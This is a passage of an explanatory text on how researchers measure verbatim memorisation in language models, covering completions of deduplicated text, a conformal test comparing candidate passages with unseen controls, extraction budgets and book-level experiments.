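Some researchers have drawn a more sweeping conclusion from completions of unseen text, namely that extraction is unreliable evidence of memorisation in general. The main experiments come from Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. (The Liu who led the fine-tuning study of copyrighted books is a different person.)

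Researchers trained models of GPT-2's design, with up to 2.8 billion parameters, on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether greedy decoding produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model completed 151,598 sequences. The researchers deleted every exact copy of these sequences from the data, trained a new model from scratch and repeated the test. The new model still completed about 40 per cent of the deleted sequences.

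Many of the surviving sequences come from web pages built on a template. For example, a genealogy website has a page for each surname, and each page says that the site's community maintains the history of that name. If the researchers delete the sentence for one surname, the model still learns the wording from the pages for other surnames. Other examples include standard citations from a study-guide website and daily descriptions of the phases of the moon.

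*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) set up the same experiment with a small OLMo 2 model and 1,000 memorised sequences. Many of the texts the model completed were software licences and other boilerplate. Such texts exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting exact copies removes only some of them.

Liu and colleagues also tried stricter filters. The strictest deleted any passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, which removed about 31 per cent of all the training text, compared with 0.05 per cent for the exact filter. New models trained on the remaining text still completed about 1 per cent of the sequences, or roughly 1,500 for the 1.6-billion-parameter model. These were mostly simple patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, which a model can continue without having seen that particular text.

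Liu and colleagues picked a few of the surviving sequences at random, searched the original data for similar text, and found near-duplicates of every one. They also report no case in which a model had creatively composed a missing text. They therefore claim only that a rule that looks for matching runs of tokens can classify a text as absent from the training data when very similar text is present, a narrower claim than their title might suggest.

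They exploited this weakness in a second experiment. They chose three texts of about 1,000 characters each, including part of a newspaper article, that were too recent to be in the models' training data. They created up to 2,000 damaged versions of each text and fine-tuned models on those versions. One method replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different places in each version. Even the smallest model, with half a billion parameters, could then complete one of the texts word for word. Randomly changing the case of letters also worked well, but cutting the text into pieces of 25 tokens mostly failed.

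A filter that looks for long matching runs would find nothing in the damaged versions, but together they contain the whole text, and the model learned it from them. The experiment is a good argument against such filters, but it doesn't show a model producing a text it never learned about.

### The reply about near-duplicates

Cooper and colleagues respond to both this study and *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), which they cite for the same argument against extraction. They object that neither study removed near-duplicates of training text from the sequences it treated as unseen. If a model has memorised one version of a licence and completes a slightly different version, memory explains the match. They add that even a valid negative result would apply only to the procedure that produced it.

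Liu and colleagues' own search supports the objection for the 40 per cent. The objection is less convincing for the last 1 per cent, because few close copies can have passed the strictest filter. Those completions seem to be ordinary prediction, so they show that a match alone does not prove memorisation. Cooper and colleagues agree, which is why they compare seen with unseen text. The two papers share an author, Percy Liang.

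The objection to Morris and colleagues follows the same logic but is less conclusive. It shows that near-duplicates could explain completions of supposedly unseen text, but not how many they do explain. Finding that out would require removing the near-duplicates and measuring again.

Liu and colleagues' results matter most in disputes about a particular source. If similar text exists elsewhere, a completion cannot prove that a developer used one website or one edition of a book. But if the text is long and hard to predict, a completion is still good evidence that the model trained on it or on something very close to it.

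Researchers choose how close two sequences must be to count as a match. In their near-verbatim experiments, Cooper and colleagues allow differences of up to five tokens, while Liu and colleagues searched for sequences within 19 edits. The same sequence may therefore count as seen under one limit but not another.

### Candidates, controls and the p-value

The 50-token rule in the ChatGPT study came from an informal comparison with news articles too recent to be in the training sets. Cooper and colleagues turn this kind of check into a statistical test with a known error rate.

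The passages under test are called candidates. The tester also collects controls, which are passages that the model can't have been trained on. Candidates and controls should come from the same kind of source and have the same format and length. The tester must use the same model, decoding procedure, type of prompt and scoring method for both. The score is normally the probability that the model produces the passage after its prompt.

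If a candidate scores far above the controls, predictability is a poor explanation. To define "far above", Cooper and colleagues use a conformal test, a method that relies only on the order of the scores. With N controls, the candidate's p-value is

p = (1 + number of controls that score at least as high as the candidate) / (N + 1)

Suppose there are 99 controls and three of them score at least as high as the candidate. Then

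p = (1 + 3) / (99 + 1) = 0.04

The extra 1 in the numerator and the denominator counts the candidate itself. If the model had never seen the candidate, the candidate would be one more passage of the same kind as the controls. It would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, so its chance of being among the top four would be 4 per cent.

This argument requires exchangeability, which means that swapping an unseen candidate with any of the controls would make no statistical difference. The scores can follow any distribution. Ties count against the candidate, so they can only make the test stricter. The exposure measure for planted canaries uses a similar ranking, in which the controls are the strings that the researchers did not plant.

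### Choosing a threshold

Before looking at any scores, the tester chooses the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α. A false positive here is an unseen passage that the tester declares memorised. The next step is to calculate

K = α(N + 1), rounded down to a whole number

The threshold is the K-th highest control score, and a candidate counts as memorised only if it scores strictly higher. The table shows how this works with 99 controls and whether the candidate from the example counts as memorised.

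| Chosen rate α | K | Score the candidate has to beat | Candidate with p = 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | The fifth-highest control | Counts as memorised |
| 1% | 1 | The highest control | No claim |
| 0.5% | 0 | None is high enough | No claim |

An unseen passage of the same kind as the controls passes with probability at most K/(N + 1), which is never more than α. The lowest nonzero rate a tester can guarantee with N controls is 1/(N + 1), so a rate of 0.1 per cent requires at least 999 controls.

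The test also needs no special rule to exclude "repeat after me" prompts. The model copies unseen passages as readily as seen ones, so the controls score as high as the candidates, and the threshold rises until almost no candidate can exceed it. The same happens with anything else that raises both groups' scores equally, such as a prompt that leaks the text or a very predictable style.

### What the guarantee leaves open

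The chance that a flagged passage was memorised depends on how many of the candidates were memorised, so a p-value of 0.04 does not mean a 96 per cent chance of memorisation. Suppose a model has memorised ten of 1,000 candidates, and the other 990 were not in its training data. A test with a false-positive rate of 4 per cent will flag about 40 of those 990, so even if it also finds all ten memorised passages, only about a fifth of the passages it flags will be memorised.

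Cooper and colleagues point out that the guarantee covers each candidate separately. The usual correction for testing several candidates divides the permitted error among them, so with 5,000 controls, a tester who wants at most a 5 per cent chance of making any false claim can test only 250 candidates. Another established method limits the expected share of claims that are false, but the researchers did not use it in their experiments.

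The guarantee also holds only on average over the sets of controls a tester might draw. With 5,000 controls and a chosen rate of 0.1 per cent, the threshold is the fifth-highest control score. If the controls are independent random draws, the true false-positive rate is between 0.032 and 0.205 per cent for 95 per cent of such sets, and above the guaranteed average for 44 per cent. The false-positive rate in a single experiment can therefore be about twice the stated rate, but is unlikely to be much higher.

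### Ten tokens and fifty tokens of Wikipedia

Cooper and colleagues first ran this test on the base version of OLMo 2 32B. The candidates were 5,000 Wikipedia passages from the training data, taken from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023. The controls were 5,000 passages from entries dated 2024. The model received 50 tokens of each passage and had to produce the next 10 or the next 50.

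Under greedy decoding, each attempt either succeeds or fails, so the tester can't choose the false-positive rate. That rate, which the researchers call the floor, depends on how many controls the model reproduces.

| Length of the suffix | Training passages reproduced | False-positive floor | Floor as a share of the training rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tokens | 7.54% | 1.84% | About 24% |
| 50 tokens | 0.74% | 0.04% | About 5% |

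The controls suggest that about a quarter of the 7.54 per cent reflects predictability, although they cannot show which matches these are. A researcher who tested only training text would attribute all of it to memorisation. With a suffix of only one token, the model was right for 65 per cent of the training passages and 58 per cent of the unseen ones.

The 50-token floor comes from a single control, which contained older text that was probably in the training data. The true floor is therefore even closer to zero, and the 5 per cent share is too high.

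The longer suffix gave fewer matches, but it is the better test. The researchers showed this by using exact probabilities instead of greedy decoding and setting the false-positive rate to about 0.1 per cent for both lengths. Some unseen 10-token suffixes are so predictable that a candidate needs a probability above 0.95 to pass. A 50-token candidate needs only a probability above 0.0000089, because unseen suffixes of that length hardly ever reach it. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the researchers counted 2.64 per cent of the 50-token suffixes as memorised and 1.06 per cent of the 10-token ones.

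The researchers also compared three sizes of OLMo 2. A larger model predicts all text better, so its higher scores on training passages don't by themselves show that it has memorised more. They therefore set a separate threshold for each model, using the same controls. At a false-positive rate of 10 per cent, the share of 50-token suffixes they counted as memorised rose from 15.8 per cent for the 7-billion-parameter model to 19.8 per cent for the 13-billion and 23.2 per cent for the 32-billion. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, the share was 2.7 per cent for the smallest model and 3.7 per cent for both larger ones.

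### Whole books

The conformal guarantee does not apply to a study of one particular book, because a book is not a random sample from a population and its overlapping passages are not independent. Cooper and colleagues instead compared each of four books from Llama 3.1's training data with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff.

Researchers moved a 100-token window in small steps through an older book and a newer one. At each step, they calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B would produce the last 50 tokens when given the first 50. They rounded the highest probability from the newer book up to the next power of ten and used that as the threshold for the older book. They then measured how much of the older book lay in 50-token endings with probabilities above the threshold.

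| Book in the training data | Newer book used as control | Threshold | Share of the book above it | Share at least 100,000 times above it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10⁻²¹ | 68.5% | 55.6% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10⁻²⁷ | 53.3% | 46.4% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10⁻²⁴ | 31.3% | 28.4% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10⁻²⁴ | One window | Not reported |

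Even a probability as low as 10⁻²¹ for a 50-token passage can be evidence of memorisation. It corresponds to an average of about 38 per cent for each correct token, and the model never did that well over a full window of Dan Brown's new prose in *The Secret of Secrets*. If the model picked 50 tokens blindly from its vocabulary of about 128,000, the probability of a given passage would be around 10⁻²⁵⁵. Almost any fluent sentence would look memorised when compared with blind chance, so the researchers use unseen prose for comparison instead.

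One control book is a small basis for a threshold, because another might have contained a more predictable passage. Even if the model had memorised neither book, a few windows of the older one could score higher than the best window of the newer one by chance. Chance can't explain why two-thirds of *The Da Vinci Code* exceeded the threshold, but a single passage just above it is weak evidence of memorisation.

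Plot knowledge from reviews and summaries is a more serious alternative explanation, because it makes the text of *The Da Vinci Code* easier to predict than that of a novel published after the model's training. Cooper and colleagues reduce this problem in two of the pairs by choosing books from the same series, which share characters and plot elements, but each new book still has a new story. Passages far above the threshold are therefore better evidence of memorisation than those just above it.

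### Memorised but out of reach

A passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ will never appear in practice. If a model produces a passage with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of getting it at least once in n attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this to 95 per cent and solving for n gives

n = log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

which is close to 3/p when p is small.

| Probability per attempt | Attempts for a 95% chance of success |
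|---|---|
| 0.005 | About 600 |
| 0.00003 | About 100,000 |
| 10⁻²¹ | About 3 × 10²¹ |

At a thousand attempts per second, the last row would take nearly seven times the age of the universe.

Cooper and colleagues give 100,000 as an example of a realistic number of attempts. With that many, a tester could expect to extract 12.3 per cent of *The Da Vinci Code* verbatim, although 68.5 per cent of the book counts as memorised. To be extractable, a 50-token suffix needs an average probability of about 81 per cent per token, more than twice the 38 per cent needed to count as memorised. If up to five tokens may differ, the extractable share rises to 18.7 per cent.

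The researchers therefore propose calling a passage "extractably memorised" only if it passes the matched comparison and a stated procedure can also produce it within a stated budget. Researchers choose the budget, so a figure for extractable text means little unless the budget is reported too.

Beam search is an alternative to random sampling that keeps several promising continuations at each step and extends them all. One version returns 800 continuations using about as much compute as 20 random samples, and it can recover some passages that random sampling would rarely produce. The 12.3 per cent figure applies to random sampling with a 50-token prefix from the book, so it is not a limit on other attacks.

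The difference between the two percentages could matter in court. Lemley and Cooper expect copyright law to treat a model as containing a copy of a work only if the work is straightforward to extract. Most of the text that Cooper and colleagues count as memorised in *The Da Vinci Code* might not meet that test.

### Contaminated and mismatched controls

A passage with a recent date can contain older text. Wikipedia editors reuse existing text, and *Sunrise on the Reaping* repeatedly quotes "The Raven". When such text gets into the controls, the model gives it a high score and the threshold rises, so the tester misses some memorised passages but makes no additional false claims of memorisation.

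A few bad controls can greatly lower the measured rate of memorisation. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 control passages in their Wikipedia experiment contained older text. At the strictest false-positive rate, about 0.02 per cent, removing them raised the share of 50-token suffixes counted as memorised from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent. For the books, they used Claude to search the web for the sources of the highest-scoring control passages, and a person checked each match before they removed the passage.

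The training books were not cleaned in the same way. If an older book quotes a famous poem, those lines count towards the book's memorised share. The model has memorised the lines, but they are not evidence that it learned them from that book, because it may have learned them from another source.

Poorly matched controls are more dangerous than contamination because they can produce false claims of memorisation. If the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, the threshold is too low and predictable text will pass as memorised. Someone who tested software licences with newspaper articles as controls would find a lot of "memorised" text whether or not the model had trained on the licences.

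Sometimes no good match exists. For example, there will be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle, so a tester would have to use other unseen mysteries or general English prose. Cooper and colleagues accept such controls if the tester describes them and limits the claim to what they support. For the books they tested, they also applied the highest of the four thresholds, 10⁻²¹, to every title, which can only reduce the share counted as memorised.

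A failed test is not evidence that a text was absent from the training data, and neither is a failed extraction. *Killer Instinct* was in Llama 3.1's training data, yet only one of its windows scored above the threshold.
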